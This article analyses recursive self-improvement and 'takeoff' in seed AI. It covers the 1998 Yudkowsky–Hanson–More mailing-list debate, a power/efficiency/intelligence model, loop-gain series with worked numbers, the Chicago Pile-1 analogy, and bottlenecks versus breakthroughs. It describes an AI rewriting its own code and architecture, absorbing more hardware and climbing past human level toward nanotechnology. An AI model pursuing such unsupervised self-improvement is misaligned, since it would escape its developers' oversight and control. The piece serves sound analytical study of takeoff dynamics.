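# Recursive self-improvement in seed AI: breakthroughs, bottlenecks and the feedback between efficiency and intelligence

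## Seed AI and the three quantities in the argument

An AI that reached roughly human ability might go far beyond it within a short time, or it might stay near that level for years. The main reason to expect a rapid rise is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI's improvements make it better at further improving itself or a successor. Writers on the subject use the term "takeoff" for the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level. They disagree about how long a takeoff would last and whether it would be smooth or come in jumps.

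The idea goes back at least to the statistician I. J. Good, who reasoned in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines. The result would be an "intelligence explosion". He expected the first such machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" and all later ones to be made by machines.

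Good's reasoning leaves open how much better each machine would be than the one before. If the gains shrink quickly enough, there is no intelligence explosion. In 1998 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to answer this question with an argument about how an AI's software, hardware and intelligence affect one another.

### How the argument arose

The occasion was a debate about the "singularity", an idea of the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Vinge held that a few more years of technical progress could plausibly create superhuman intelligence, and that later progress would be harder to understand than any past advance. The economist Robin Hanson thought the idea had been discussed a lot but criticized little. Hanson recounts in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and from 6 to 20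 September 1998 anyone could join a discussion on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of far-future technology.

The philosopher Max More, one of the thirteen, had no doubt that somebody would eventually build human-level AI, but he doubted that it would lead immediately to drastic superintelligence. He argued that running a mind faster does not give it better ideas, and that a faster mind would still have to do experiments and wait for the results. More pointed out that humans already have human-level intelligence, and cognitive scientists have not managed to use it to raise anyone to a higher level. A single AI might outpace a single person, but a community of people can divide up a research problem. He thought enormous improvements in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries.

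Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, called this the best objection anyone had raised, because it was a question about cognitive science and therefore had an answer. He began listing every property of a self-improving AI that would affect the answer, but realised that the list needed its own page. It became *Coding a Transhuman AI*, a design document that he announced on 7 September, when it was about half finished at 210 kilobytes. He credited More for the challenge.

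Yudkowsky's reply to More starts from the claim that a human-equivalent AI would not really be equivalent to a human, because it would combine human-style thought with the speed and exactness of ordinary software. He gives the example of the chess champion Garry Kasparov merged with the chess computer Deep Blue. This Kasparov could wonder how to get a queen to a certain square and have a million moves checked in a fraction of a second. For programming, the equivalent would be a module that perceives code directly, much as the human visual cortex perceives shapes. An AI with all the human abilities plus these advantages would program better than the people who built it.

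Yudkowsky then raised a difficulty for his own position. All humans have roughly the same level of intelligence, and that level could be a universal bottleneck, where further self-improvement yields too little to continue. He answered that human brains do not design themselves. Genes give rise to a process that wires the brain, and the resulting intelligence plays no part in the wiring. Where human intelligence stopped is therefore poor evidence about where a self-rewriting program would stop. This rebuts the analogy but gives no positive reason to think that an AI would get further, and Yudkowsky conceded more than once on the same page that More could be right.

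He himself expected a bottleneck followed by "a sharp snap upwards, rather than a steady increase". The snap would begin below human level, pass it rapidly and stop only when the AI was intelligent enough to build what he called rapid infrastructure, chiefly nanotechnology. He guessed that the bottleneck would come when the AI could speed up its parts but did not yet understand its overall design, or architecture. EURISKO, an earlier self-modifying program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, had stalled at a similar point.

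Yudkowsky (1998) posted extracts from the page to the list on 7 September, under the subject line *Human AI to superhuman*. Hanson (1998) replied the next day, asking where the conclusion came from if not from comparison with other cases of growing intelligence. Yudkowsky answered, in part, "I designed the thing and this is how I think it will work". He argued that analogy was the wrong tool because nature contains no self-enhancing intelligences. He may be right about that, but his own argument rested on reasoning about an unfinished design that nobody had built. On 11 September Hanson said he should probably stop responding to Yudkowsky, to bring the list back to Vinge. The exchange continued until 1 October, well past the official end of the discussion, and the most careful definitions come from its last days.

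The same debate supplied some of the vocabulary that later writers use. In a post collected in Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Vinge sorted the possible futures into no singularity, a "hard takeoff" and a "soft takeoff". He thought a very hard takeoff was most likely. He ranked no singularity second, because people might never learn to manage the complexity of large software. The terms "hard" and "soft" tend to conflate how fast a takeoff is with how discontinuous it is, and the two are better kept separate. Yudkowsky's snap is a claim about discontinuity. He allowed that a seed AI might run so slowly that people could watch the snap "in slow motion".

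### What makes an AI a seed AI

Yudkowsky coined the term "seed AI". He explained to the same mailing list that a seed AI understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its own architecture (Yudkowsky, 1999). It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses the new intelligence to redesign itself again, and continues until it reaches the limits of its hardware or can create nanotechnology. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) added that its makers design it from the start to understand and modify itself.

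A program that only learns from data does not change how it learns. When a program learns to recognise handwriting, each example adjusts its internal numbers a little and its readings improve, but the rule for making the adjustments stays as the programmer wrote it. A seed AI could in principle inspect its learning rule, find it wasteful and write a better one. Yudkowsky called systems that learn in a single domain by prespecified methods "tool-level AI". According to the wiki of LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI, learning methods made machines better at various tasks without enabling them to understand and improve their own programming.

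Rewriting code is not enough to make a program a seed AI either. An optimizing compiler, which turns a programmer's text into fast machine instructions, also rewrites code. It can even compile itself, after which it runs faster but produces the same output as before. Because its set of routines is fixed, it can't improve any further once it has applied them everywhere.

A seed AI is distinctive because its improvements change the system that makes them. In the reply to Hanson, Yudkowsky described humans as "A" optimized by "B", where B is evolution, and a seed AI as "C" optimized by "C". The 2002 paper uses this difference to distinguish weak from strong self-improvement. Yudkowsky's example of the weak kind is human culture, which has grown exponentially because knowledge makes it easier to acquire more knowledge, while the brains acquiring it have stayed roughly constant. In the strong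 kind, the improver gets better as well, and he thought no known process provided a precedent for this.

Strong self-improvement isn't necessarily faster. A young seed AI would be a weak programmer, and Yudkowsky expected its human programmers to do nearly all the useful work for a long while. Unlike human culture, a seed AI would not start with a powerful intelligence behind it, so he did not conclude that its early growth would be even exponential. He also warned against treating self-improvement as an easy way to get AI in the first place, because the loop produces nothing until there is some intelligence for it to work with.

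### Power, efficiency and intelligence

*Singularity Analysis* describes the state of a seed AI with three quantities. When Hanson complained that the argument looked muddled, Yudkowsky asked in a message of 24 September 1998 whether each quantity in turn was well defined.

Power is the raw computing capacity available to the AI, now usually called compute. Running the same program on twice the hardware doubles the power. Yudkowsky considered power "pretty much" well defined. He hedged because a thousand processors that each do a billion operations a second are not quite the same as one processor that does a trillion. Some calculations have to go step by step, and the software must divide up the rest. How well it does so is partly a matter of efficiency.

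Efficiency is how much intelligence the AI's software gets from a given amount of power. If a rewritten program reaches the same result in the same time with half the computation, its efficiency has doubled. Yudkowsky, who called this quantity "optimization" on the mailing list, considered it well defined because anyone can measure such a speedup. He proposed measuring an AI's skill at optimizing by the speedups in the code it writes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a very similar test. The company gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI, and measures how much faster the model can make the code run while it still passes the same correctness checks.

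Intelligence is the hardest of the three quantities to define. In this argument it means mainly the ability to design and write better AI software, and a program is more intelligent than its predecessor if it can design what the predecessor could not. For example, the old version might only have been able to speed up its existing routines, while the new one can invent a routine for a kind of problem that nobody had programmed it to handle. Yudkowsky's answer to whether intelligence is well defined was "Of course not", because it is made up of memories, analogies, goals and many specialised skills. He thought the best anyone could do was to pick out a part of it, such as skill at writing code, measured by particular programming tasks, or skill at inventing new physical technologies in fields such as molecular engineering and protein folding.

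Code-writing is a sensible part to pick because it is the part that feeds back into the AI's own software. But an AI could excel at programming tasks and remain well short of human ability elsewhere, so a programming measure can show that self-improvement is under way without answering More's question.

"Efficiency" also means different things on the web page and the mailing list, which affects what the argument has to prove. On the page, efficiency is a function that gives the level of intelligence the software reaches at each level of power, so any improvement to the software, including a new architecture, counts as a gain in efficiency. On the list, optimization covers only the speed and size of the code, and new abilities count towards intelligence.

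Under the first definition, an AI that becomes more efficient on fixed hardware has also become more intelligent, so the only open question is whether, and by how much, more intelligence increases efficiency. The second definition adds the question of whether the computing power freed by a speedup can produce any more intelligence. Sometimes it produces very little of the relevant kind. For example, a chess program that runs twice as fast can look somewhat further ahead, but it is no closer to being able to write a chess program.

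### Why Yudkowsky holds power fixed

Yudkowsky argued that an AI's power is constant in the short term, or at least has a definite maximum, "even if that maximum is the entire Internet", because the AI can use only the hardware it can reach. Beyond that, power grows at the pace of the human chip industry, which in 1998 meant doubling about every eighteen months. The AI could speed this up only once it was intelligent enough to improve circuit design or help with nanotechnology. Rewriting code needs no new factories, so the AI might complete many rounds of self-improvement before its power doubles once.

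Hanson proposed the notation P for power, O for optimization and I for intelligence. Each has a rate of improvement when the AI works on it, and each rate depends on the current levels of all three. In a message of 1 October 1998, Yudkowsky accepted the scheme with one quibble and set the AI's contribution to P at zero until very late in the process. He added that he wasn't sure whether this was optimism or pessimism.

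Holding power fixed mostly serves to isolate the software in the argument. Any gain in intelligence then has to come from the AI's work on its own program, and a large jump on fixed hardware would be more striking than one that happened while the hardware was growing.

Fixed computing power is a realistic assumption for an isolated program over a short period, but it fits much less well if the program belongs to an organisation with money to spend. By 2002 Yudkowsky was listing the ability to absorb new hardware among the advantages of AI over human brains. He noted that a project with an important result to show might attract new funding, then buy or rent hundreds of times as much computing power without waiting for chips to improve.

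### From hand-written programs to trained models

In the 1998 picture, people write an AI by hand and it then edits its own source code. Today's leading systems are trained networks, in which a training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets billions of numbers. Lawfare reports that Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares call such systems "grown, not crafted". "Self-improvement" now mostly means that AI helps to build its successor. Anthropic reserves "recursive self-improvement" for an AI that could do the whole job autonomously. It wrote in June 2026 that "we are not there yet", although Claude was by then writing more than 80% of the code the company merged.

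Language models blur the old line between a seed AI and a program that merely learns. A language model acquires its abilities through a training method that people chose in advance, which in 2002 would have marked it as tool-level AI. But it can also read and rewrite the code for that method, and so affect how the next model learns.

Power, efficiency and intelligence still apply, but a developer now needs computing power both to train a model and to run it, and these are separate expenses. The seed AI described in 1998 could in principle improve itself by editing a file and restarting. If an improvement takes effect only in the next model, somebody has to pay for another training run before the next round of self-improvement can begin.

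## How efficiency and intelligence feed back on each other

With power fixed, Yudkowsky's argument rests on two relationships. Power and efficiency together determine how intelligent the AI is, and its intelligence determines how efficient it can make its own code. Yudkowsky called the second relationship "non-obvious", but he held that the more intelligent the AI is, the better it can optimize its code.

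Suppose a seed AI spends most of its computing time searching for better versions of its own routines, and it finds a way to do this search with half the computation. It can use the computation it saves to consider twice as many rewrites or to examine each one more closely. If the larger search finds a rewrite that the old one would have missed, the gain in efficiency has led to a gain in intelligence, which may lead to more efficiency. If the larger search finds nothing new, the AI has gained only efficiency.

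A loop can therefore exist and still be too weak to matter. Yudkowsky and Hanson resumed their argument on a blog in 2008, and in *Sustained Strong Recursion* Yudkowsky suggested testing a loop by changing the input and seeing how much the output changes. One commenter held that progress in chips was already recursive because engineers use existing computers to design new chips. Yudkowsky imagined giving Intel's engineers computers that were ten years out of date. He guessed that chip capacity would then double about every nineteen months instead of every eighteen, which would make the loop very weak. Another commenter objected that nobody could design modern chips on machines that old, and Yudkowsky had no inside knowledge of Intel. He also imagined engineers who were themselves software running on the chips they designed. If they got chips from six doublings ahead, they would work 64 times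 as fast.

A compiler that compiles itself speeds up only once, and Yudkowsky compared it to someone who buys a single bond and spends the interest. In the comments, Hanson pointed out that several factors can reinforce one another in a loop without growth accelerating. Yudkowsky agreed that most AIs would not take off. He needed a measure of the loop's strength to say which ones would, and his 1998 page contains half of that measure.

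### The slope de/di and the other half of the loop

A graph can show the AI's intelligence along the bottom and the efficiency it can give its own code up the side. The slope of the curve, de/di, is the extra efficiency that comes from one extra unit of intelligence. A slightly more intelligent AI can write much more efficient code where the curve is steep, but extra intelligence hardly helps where it is flat.

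Yudkowsky wrote that an AI has bottlenecked when "the derivative of de/di is close to zero". This must be a slip, because the derivative of de/di is the rate at which the slope changes, which is zero on any straight line, including a steep one. He clearly meant that the slope flattens out, as he describes later in the same sentence. He also says that in a bottleneck the series of increments "sums to zero", but he must mean that the increments themselves shrink towards zero.

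The slope de/di covers only the step from intelligence to efficiency. The AI also has to turn the added efficiency back into intelligence. Let E(i) be the efficiency that an AI of intelligence i can give its code, and let F(e) be the intelligence that code of efficiency e produces on the available hardware. The loop gain is the slope of one curve multiplied by the slope of the other:

loop gain = E′(i) × F′(e)

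E′(i) is Yudkowsky's de/di. F′(e) is not simply its reciprocal, because E depends on how good a programmer the AI is, while F depends on what its software can do with spare computing power.

For example, suppose that 10 extra units of intelligence let the AI make its code 20% more efficient. If each 1% of efficiency then adds 0.25 units of intelligence, the AI gets 5 units back and the loop gain is 0.5. If each 1% adds 0.55 units, it gets 11 back and the gain is 1.1. The slope de/di is the same in both cases, but the improvements die away in the first and grow in the second. Yudkowsky recognised that either half of the loop could fail, though his notation has a symbol for only one of them. He suggested that bigger brains had not set off runaway growth in humans because the conversion of power into intelligence, or of intelligence into efficiency, might be flat at that point.

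In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky said that how much intelligence a system gains from spare computing power depends on its algorithm. A chess program that searches through raw moves needs exponentially more computing time to keep raising its rating, while people seem to improve steadily as they study more. He thought this was because people learn the regularities of the game. He took some encouragement from human evolution, where a brain about three times the size of a typical primate's, with better "software", was enough to produce human intelligence. He admitted that such comparisons are risky, since the improvement might have come mostly from the software.

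He suggested that 10,000 times the computing power might speed up self-improvement only tenfold in an AI somewhere between the chess program and the human player. He called this "quite a speedup", which it would be if the AI acquired the hardware. On fixed hardware, though, the AI would have to make its code 10,000 times as efficient to get the same tenfold gain, and find another factor of 10,000 to repeat it. The number was only an illustration, but it shows how large de/di might have to be to make up for poor returns in the other half of the loop.

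An AI could also use the freed computing power to run more copies of itself. Recent economic models assume it does, as the philosopher Toby Ord explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). They treat AI labour as computing power multiplied by efficiency, so doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers. This avoids the need to measure intelligence. Ord calls the resulting growth an "efficiency explosion" and regards it as a lower bound, since the AI could also work on becoming smarter. He also warns that even unlimited efficiency might leave an AI poor at tasks whose answers are hard to grade cleanly. If progress in designing AI depends on judgements of that kind, extra copies would help less than the models assume.

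### Adding up the increments

Suppose programmers make a change that adds 10 units of intelligence, and the loop gain stays constant. With a gain of 0.5, the AI uses those 10 units to gain 5 more, then 2.5, then 1.25, and so on. The increments after the first add up to half the total S, so S = 10 + 0.5S, which gives S = 20. For any gain g below 1, the total is 10/(1 − g), so a gain of 0.9 gives 100. With a gain of 1 or more, the increments never shrink and the total has no limit.

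| Loop gain | First four increments | Total after 10 increments | Total after 50 increments | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 10, 9, 8.1, 7.3 | 65 | 99 | 100 |
| 1 | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 100 | 500 | none |
| 1.1 | 10, 11, 12.1, 13.3 | 159 | 11,639 | none |

A loop with a gain below 1 is still useful. A gain of 0.5 doubles the value of every improvement the programmers make, and a gain of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. But when the programmers stop, the AI soon stops improving too. This fits Yudkowsky's claim to Hanson in September 1998 that slow improvements happen only because of "human intervention or added power".

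The closer the gain is to 1, the more a small change matters. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 lifts the total from 20 to 25, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 lifts the total from 100 to 1,000. Early on, it would be hard to tell a gain just below 1 from one just above it. After four increments, an AI with a gain of 0.9 has added 34 units and one with a gain of 1.1 has added 46. Ord similarly says that feedback models in general are extremely sensitive near their thresholds and that measurements of AI ability are rough.

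A real AI's gain would not stay constant, because both curves bend. Suppose it is 1.2 for three rounds, while the AI clears up some wasteful part of its design, and 0.5 from then on. The increments are 10, 12, 14.4, 17.3, 8.6, 4.3 and so on, totaling about 71. Improvements also come in whole pieces, since the AI either finds a faster routine or doesn't. If the smallest improvement available is worth 1 unit, a series that starts at 10 with a constant gain of 0.5 stops after four increments, at a total of 18.75.

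The gain also depends on how one measures intelligence. Suppose an AI's score goes from 100 to 200, then 400, then 800. The increments double, so the gain is 2. On a scale that adds one point for every doubling, the same AI improves by one point each time, so the gain is only 1. Ord points out that chess ratings are logarithmic in this way, so chess programs can improve linearly by rating and exponentially by their odds of winning. Nobody has shown which scale is the natural one for intelligence. Claims about whether the AI eventually passes every level, or gains a particular ability such as designing a new kind of chip, are safer than claims about the exact size of the gain, because switching between a score and its logarithm does not affect them.

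### Bottlenecks, breakthroughs and the Transcend Point

On the mailing list, Yudkowsky assumed that the total of the series would be finite on fixed power. He said the AI had bottlenecked if the total was small and had achieved a breakthrough if it was large. He mainly wanted to know whether the AI would end up able to build technologies such as nanotechnology, or unambiguously better than humans in every domain.

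By this definition, a breakthrough does not require a gain above 1. A steady gain of 0.99 eventually adds 1,000 units, while a series of only five increments with a gain of 1.1 adds 61. So whether the gain is above or below 1 is a good guide to whether improvements are currently growing or shrinking, but not to how far the AI will get.

The 1998 page gives a stricter description of the Transcend Point. Beyond it, each increment of intelligence leads to an equal or greater one, "or at any rate an increment that sustains the reaction". Yudkowsky guessed that an AI would reach this point when it understood its own architecture, but he attached "no great force" to the guess. The phrase about sustaining the reaction loosens the definition because, as Ord notes, a total can grow without limit even though each addition is smaller than the one before. Suppose the increments are 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and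 so on, each being 10 divided by its place in the series. Such a reaction would sustain itself but achieve very little, because the total, though unbounded, would take more than 12,000 increments to reach 100.

At the Singularity Point, the AI's intelligence increases its power as well as its efficiency, for instance because it can now design better hardware. These gains add up. If 10 units of intelligence lead to 7 more through better code and 4 more through better hardware, the loop gain is 1.1, although neither route alone would bring it to 1. Yudkowsky expected software to carry the AI to this point. He wrote that opinions differ on whether the reaction then goes on forever, reaches infinity in a finite time, or dies out unimaginably far above human intelligence. If it dies out sooner, he calls the point where power joined the loop an Inflexion Point instead. An observer could not tell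 the two kinds of point apart until the growth had ended.

The series counts trips round the loop and does not give their length, which Ord calls the generation time. A gain of 1.1 might produce sudden growth if each round took a day and very gradual growth if each took three years. Generation time also decides whether "infinity after finite time" is possible even on paper. If the first round takes two years and each later round takes half as long as the last, infinitely many rounds fit into four years. If the rounds can never be shorter than some minimum, only finitely many fit, and no amount of growth per round makes up for it. Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone could bring the generation time arbitrarily close to zero. (Continuous growth equations, which economists often use for this loop, leave it out.)

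An AI that stops improving at a bottleneck may still be short of an absolute limit, beyond which no possible design could do better. More hardware or a new idea from its programmers might get it moving again. Yudkowsky thought it might even get through by "brute time", running searches ten times as wide at a tenth of the speed, as though it had ten times the power, but he doubted this would work if the AI lacked a deep insight into architecture. He rated an absolute limit "not plausible" and a bottleneck somewhere on the way to superintelligence "slightly plausible". Ord lists several ceilings between a bottleneck and an absolute limit, including the best that silicon chips can do, the best that neural networks can do and the information in the available training data. An AI stuck under one of these ceilings might need a different technology to get further.

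An AI can also improve too slowly to matter. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky describes an AI that still has plenty of improvements left to make but calculates that they will take fifty years. He counts it as "flatlined", even though its loop gain could be well above 1. That label is reasonable if the question is what happens over the next few years, but it is a poor guide to what the AI would do on faster hardware, since a shorter generation time might be all it needs to improve quickly.

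### The comparison with a nuclear pile

In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to the first artificial nuclear chain reaction. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and some of these split other atoms. The multiplication factor k is the average number of neutrons from one fission that cause another. It corresponds to loop gain in a seed AI.

Enrico Fermi's team built their pile in Chicago from layers of graphite and uranium, and he calculated that the multiplication factor, k, would reach 1 between layers 56 and 57. On 2 December 1942, with layer 57 in place, the team withdrew the last control rod in stages. After each stage the radiation rose and levelled off, as the total does in a series with a gain below 1. In the afternoon Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and announced that this time the reading would keep climbing. k was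 now 1.0006, and the radiation doubled every two minutes. Fermi let the pile run for 28 minutes, long enough for 14 doublings, or an increase of more than 16,000-fold. If k had been 0.9994, a single neutron would have led to about 1,700 in all before its chain died out.

The example shows that a small change can make a regular process of nearly identical steps behave very differently, as adding a 57th layer did. But Fermi could calculate where the threshold was. One reader commented that Yudkowsky had produced no comparable model for AI, and without one the comparison only makes a threshold plausible.

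Yudkowsky himself called the analogy inexact. Neutrons split one atom after another in the same way, but a program cannot apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice. It has to find something new each time, so he did not expect smooth growth at a calculable rate. He thought one could still describe the AI's overall progress by an average multiplication factor. The analogy is weaker still because a seed AI's gain depends on its intelligence, which is itself growing. In a pile, the number of neutrons hardly affects k over a few minutes, so a pile that has become critical stays critical until someone puts the rod back. A seed AI's gain could rise above 1, then drop below 1 again once the AI had used up the improvements that had become available, so its progress would come in jumps and stalls.

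Growth can still be slow after crossing the threshold. The reaction in Fermi's pile doubled only every two minutes because some neutrons emerge after a delay, which gives operators time to react. According to *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a pile that goes 0.65% further explodes because the chain reaction no longer depends on the delayed neutrons. The reaction suddenly speeds up because the generation time falls. For AI, the corresponding delays might be training runs or experiments, and a loop that still had to wait for them could be self-sustaining but fairly slow.

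The research group AI Impacts notes in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that older explosives also relied on chain reactions. Nuclear weapons were a big advance on them because nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones. The threshold inside each explosion therefore does not explain the jump from chemical to nuclear weapons. Similarly, a threshold inside a self-improving AI would not by itself show that the AI ends up far ahead of everything that came before.

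The comparison better illustrates the effect of hardware. Adding uranium to a pile raises k because each neutron meets more atoms on its way out. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky argues that adding computing power can do the same for an AI. Each improvement to the code applies to more hardware, so it produces more intelligence and is more likely to lead to another improvement. An AI that was improving slowly might cross the threshold just by renting more machines. He excludes AIs that are "just stupid", because they can make little use of extra hardware.

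### A wasteful seed AI and a lean one

The 1998 page applies the loop to two seed AIs that differ in how much computing power they need. Most sceptics at the time accepted that there would be enough hardware but doubted that anyone would know how to program it. Yudkowsky instead asked how much hardware a clumsy first attempt would need.

Yudkowsky thought it could take a hundred times the power of a human brain "just to create a crude and almost unconscious version" of an AI. He imagined such an AI twenty years later, still running very slowly on a tenth of the Internet. But this waste would become an advantage once the AI could remove it. If its code became as efficient as the process that wires the human brain, the AI would need only 1% of its hardware to match its old level of intelligence, and it could use the other 99% to become more intelligent. By the time it had used that up, he expected,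 it would probably have found further efficiencies.

The 99% is the amount of waste that could be reclaimed, which is different from the loop gain. An almost unconscious AI might be too poor a programmer to find any of it. Yudkowsky's claim applies only once the AI has reached the Transcend Point, and reaching it is the difficult part. A very inefficient AI would also take a long time to complete each round of self-improvement. Its human programmers might have to do most of the early work, after which a breakthrough could lead to large improvements.

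The lean AI's human programmers have done better than the brain's own wiring process. It has roughly human ability on a tenth of a brain's computing power, and the speed of software makes up for thought that is only partly human-like. It has no spare hardware, and it may be unable to improve its code, because its programmers have already made it efficient and left little to improve. In that case its gain stays below 1 and it remains at about human level, which is close to what More had suggested.

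If the balance were exactly right, he thought, the lean AI could stay where it was for years, "through two or three additional doublings of power". At the 1998 rate of one doubling every eighteen months, that means three to four and a half years, after which it would have between 0.4 and 0.8 of a brain's power. He was sure it would break through eventually, within ten years at most. By then the same trend would have given it about a hundred times its original hardware, or ten times a brain's power. He did not derive the ten-year figure, and it depends on more than the chip trend continuing. The extra hardware also has to raise the loop gain above 1. It might instead only let the AI do the same work a hundred times as fast, with each improvement still leading to a smaller one.

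## Why progress would alternate between jumps and stalls

The wasteful AI and the lean AI both stall for a while and then improve a great deal at once. Yudkowsky thought this was the general pattern. On 8 September 1998 he told Hanson that a seed AI's path would be "a series of sharp snaps and bottlenecks". He expected slow gains to come only from programmers changing the code or from extra computing power. The AI's own work would produce either a rush of improvements or almost nothing.

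The claim is that an AI's level of intelligence would be far higher at the end of a snap than at the start. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, replied that the breakthroughs of human history had raised growth rates instead. The number of Cro-Magnons, for example, did not rise a hundredfold in a few years.

Yudkowsky expected jumps and stalls because each gain in intelligence either brings enough efficiency to keep the loop going or doesn't. But that is true of any loop, including one that grows smoothly with a loop gain slightly above 1, so it doesn't by itself imply jumps. He needed a more specific claim about how software improves, which he supplied over the next three weeks.

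### Why small gains run out

Yudkowsky's first premise is that an AI can't use the same optimization trick again and again. He compared this to an old joke about compressing Usenet, a huge collection of online discussion groups, into a single byte by running a compression program on it repeatedly. This wouldn't work because the first pass removes the repetition in the text, leaving hardly anything for the second to remove.

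Yudkowsky expected that an AI that had made its code only slightly faster would find no further speedups, because it would look for them with the same methods. A large speedup would free enough computing power for the AI to redesign itself, for instance by dividing the work differently among its modules. He compared this redesign to a program going from version 1.1 to version 2.0, and he expected it to bring another large gain.

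The premise about repeating a trick is sound, but a large program contains thousands of routines, and an AI might keep finding a different small saving in each. Hanson described an AI with a list of ideas, each worth 10% if it works, which tries the easiest ones first. Yudkowsky answered that the entire list was a single increment, because he defined an increment as everything the AI could achieve from its current power, efficiency and intelligence. He added that the important question was whether the AI would then be intelligent enough to write a new list, because if it was not, it had bottlenecked.

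This makes the argument clearer, but part of the conclusion now follows from the definition. If an AI spent ten years reworking its code line by line, an observer would call that slow, steady self-improvement, while Yudkowsky would call it one large jump in slow motion. He didn't expect this to happen, because he thought each version of the AI would either reach its full potential within a few hours or get bogged down in a run that would take centuries. Either way, the programmers would change something and restart it, so any steady progress would come from their changes.

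In a mailing list exchange in February 1999, Brown (1999) wrote that fairly simple optimizations can often improve a program's performance by several orders of magnitude. Eventually the programmer runs out of known methods and has to invent new ones, which takes a lot of effort and gives erratic results. Yudkowsky replied that, as far as anyone knew, this happened only when the intelligence doing the work stayed constant. Around the human level, he said, a very slight increase in intelligence gets past most major bottlenecks. He assumed that the same was true at every other level because he had no better-supported alternative.

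The assumption that a slight increase in intelligence usually gets an AI past a bottleneck supports the case for breakthroughs but weakens the case for stalls. If this is true, an AI that has just become slightly more intelligent should often be able to find its next improvement. It would still stall if small speedups usually brought no increase in intelligence, which is possible, but Yudkowsky gave no evidence for it.

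Brown suggested that each approach to a problem offers easy gains at first and then hard ones, until somebody restates the problem in completely different terms and a new series of easy gains begins. Whether an AI could do this for its own design would depend mainly on the abilities it started with.

### The ladder

Yudkowsky also pictured the AI as climbing a ladder on which each rung lengthens the climber's arms. The rungs are levels of intelligence, and the climber's reach represents the improvements the AI can find from its current level. At each new rung, the arms grow quickly at first, then more and more slowly.

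Suppose the arms grow by 8 centimetres in the first hour, 4 in the second, 2 in the third and so on. The total growth approaches but never reaches 16 centimetres. If the next rung is 15 centimetres out of reach, the climber can grasp it after four hours. If it is 17 centimetres away, the climber will be stuck until a human gives it a boost. After four hours, only one more centimetre of growth is left, which is why Yudkowsky said that a climber who can't reach the next rung on the fourth try almost certainly won't on the sixteenth.

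A single wide gap will stop the climb, however close together the other rungs are. The ladder analogy is therefore a good reason to expect stalls, at least for an AI working alone (Yudkowsky thought that a society of researchers would progress more steadily because its members have different abilities). It is a weaker reason to expect jumps, because an AI would climb at a steady pace if the rungs were evenly spaced and each gave it just enough extra reach for the next. Progress would alternate only if wide gaps separated stretches of closely spaced rungs.

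### Why the widest gap might be architecture

Yudkowsky guessed that an AI would stall before it understood its own architecture, which would make this the widest gap in its progress. Without that understanding, he wrote, an AI "can only optimize optimizers", and it eventually runs out of things to speed up. An AI that understands how its parts work together can give itself new abilities or design a better AI. He cited EURISKO as a precedent because it had an acknowledged weakness: it couldn't program new domains for itself.

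*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* helps explain why architecture might be much harder to improve than speed. Yudkowsky argued there that evolution can find a thousand separate optimizations more easily than two changes that are useful together but harmful separately. For example, the genetic code has 64 three-letter "words", but they specify only 20 amino acids and a stop signal. Evolution could in principle make new proteins possible by giving one of the spare words to a new amino acid, but the change would wreck any complex organism unless millions of other changes occurred throughout its genes at the same time.

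Human programmers routinely plan coordinated changes, but an AI that tried one change at a time and kept whatever helped would face the same obstacle as evolution. Suppose its modules would all work better with a new format for storing memories. If the AI switched only one module, that module would no longer work with the others, so the AI would reject the change and never find out that switching all of them was an improvement.

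This makes it plausible that understanding architecture would open up many improvements at once, but the understanding itself could still come gradually. The 2002 paper predicts that a young AI would understand single elements of a system, or small groups of them, and only where the programmers have given it a clear measure of success. If it then worked its way up to larger groups, there would be some intermediate steps after all.

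Yudkowsky also expected bottlenecks before the architectural one. He thought another might come after it, when the AI has optimized itself but still lacks the raw computing power for human intelligence.

### Hanson's equations

Hanson tried to restate the argument in equations, with P, O and I for power, optimization and intelligence and a prime for the rate at which a quantity changes. If the AI worked on only one quantity at a time, it would get:

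P′ = A(P, O, I)

O′ = B(P, O, I)

I′ = C(P, O, I)

The functions A, B and C give the AI's rate of success at improving its hardware, code and intelligence. An AI that divides its time among the three in fractions a, b and c improves them at the rates aA, bB and cC.

Yudkowsky answered "Exactly", except that he thought an AI's abilities determine the level it can reach, rather than how much it can improve on what it has. An AI of low intelligence might be able to design a slow, crude chip, for example, but that would be no use to it if humans had already designed better ones. He called this a minor dispute, but it affects whether improvement can be steady. Hanson's equations allow for steady improvement because his rates can stay above zero indefinitely. If abilities set a ceiling instead, the AI stops improving when it gets there, unless its abilities have risen in the meantime.

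Yudkowsky then held P and O constant and added up the gains in intelligence. He wrote the first gain as C(P, O, I). That gain makes the AI more intelligent, so he applied C again at the new level to find the second gain, and so on. For example, an AI at level 100 might gain 10 units, then 3 more at level 110, then none at level 113.

At that point the AI would turn to its code. If it made the code twice as fast, C might no longer be zero at level 113, because the AI could now run searches that had been too slow. Yudkowsky assumed that the AI would raise I until it stalled, then raise O until that stalled, then return to I. If both stalled together and the AI still could not design better hardware, it would have reached what he called a triple bottleneck.

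The outcome then depends on how far the AI gets before it reaches the triple bottleneck. Yudkowsky guessed that an AI starting with 10^13 operations per second, human skill at optimization and the ability to design architectures would get far past human level. It could then develop nanotechnology, so A would no longer be zero and the bottleneck would no longer be triple.

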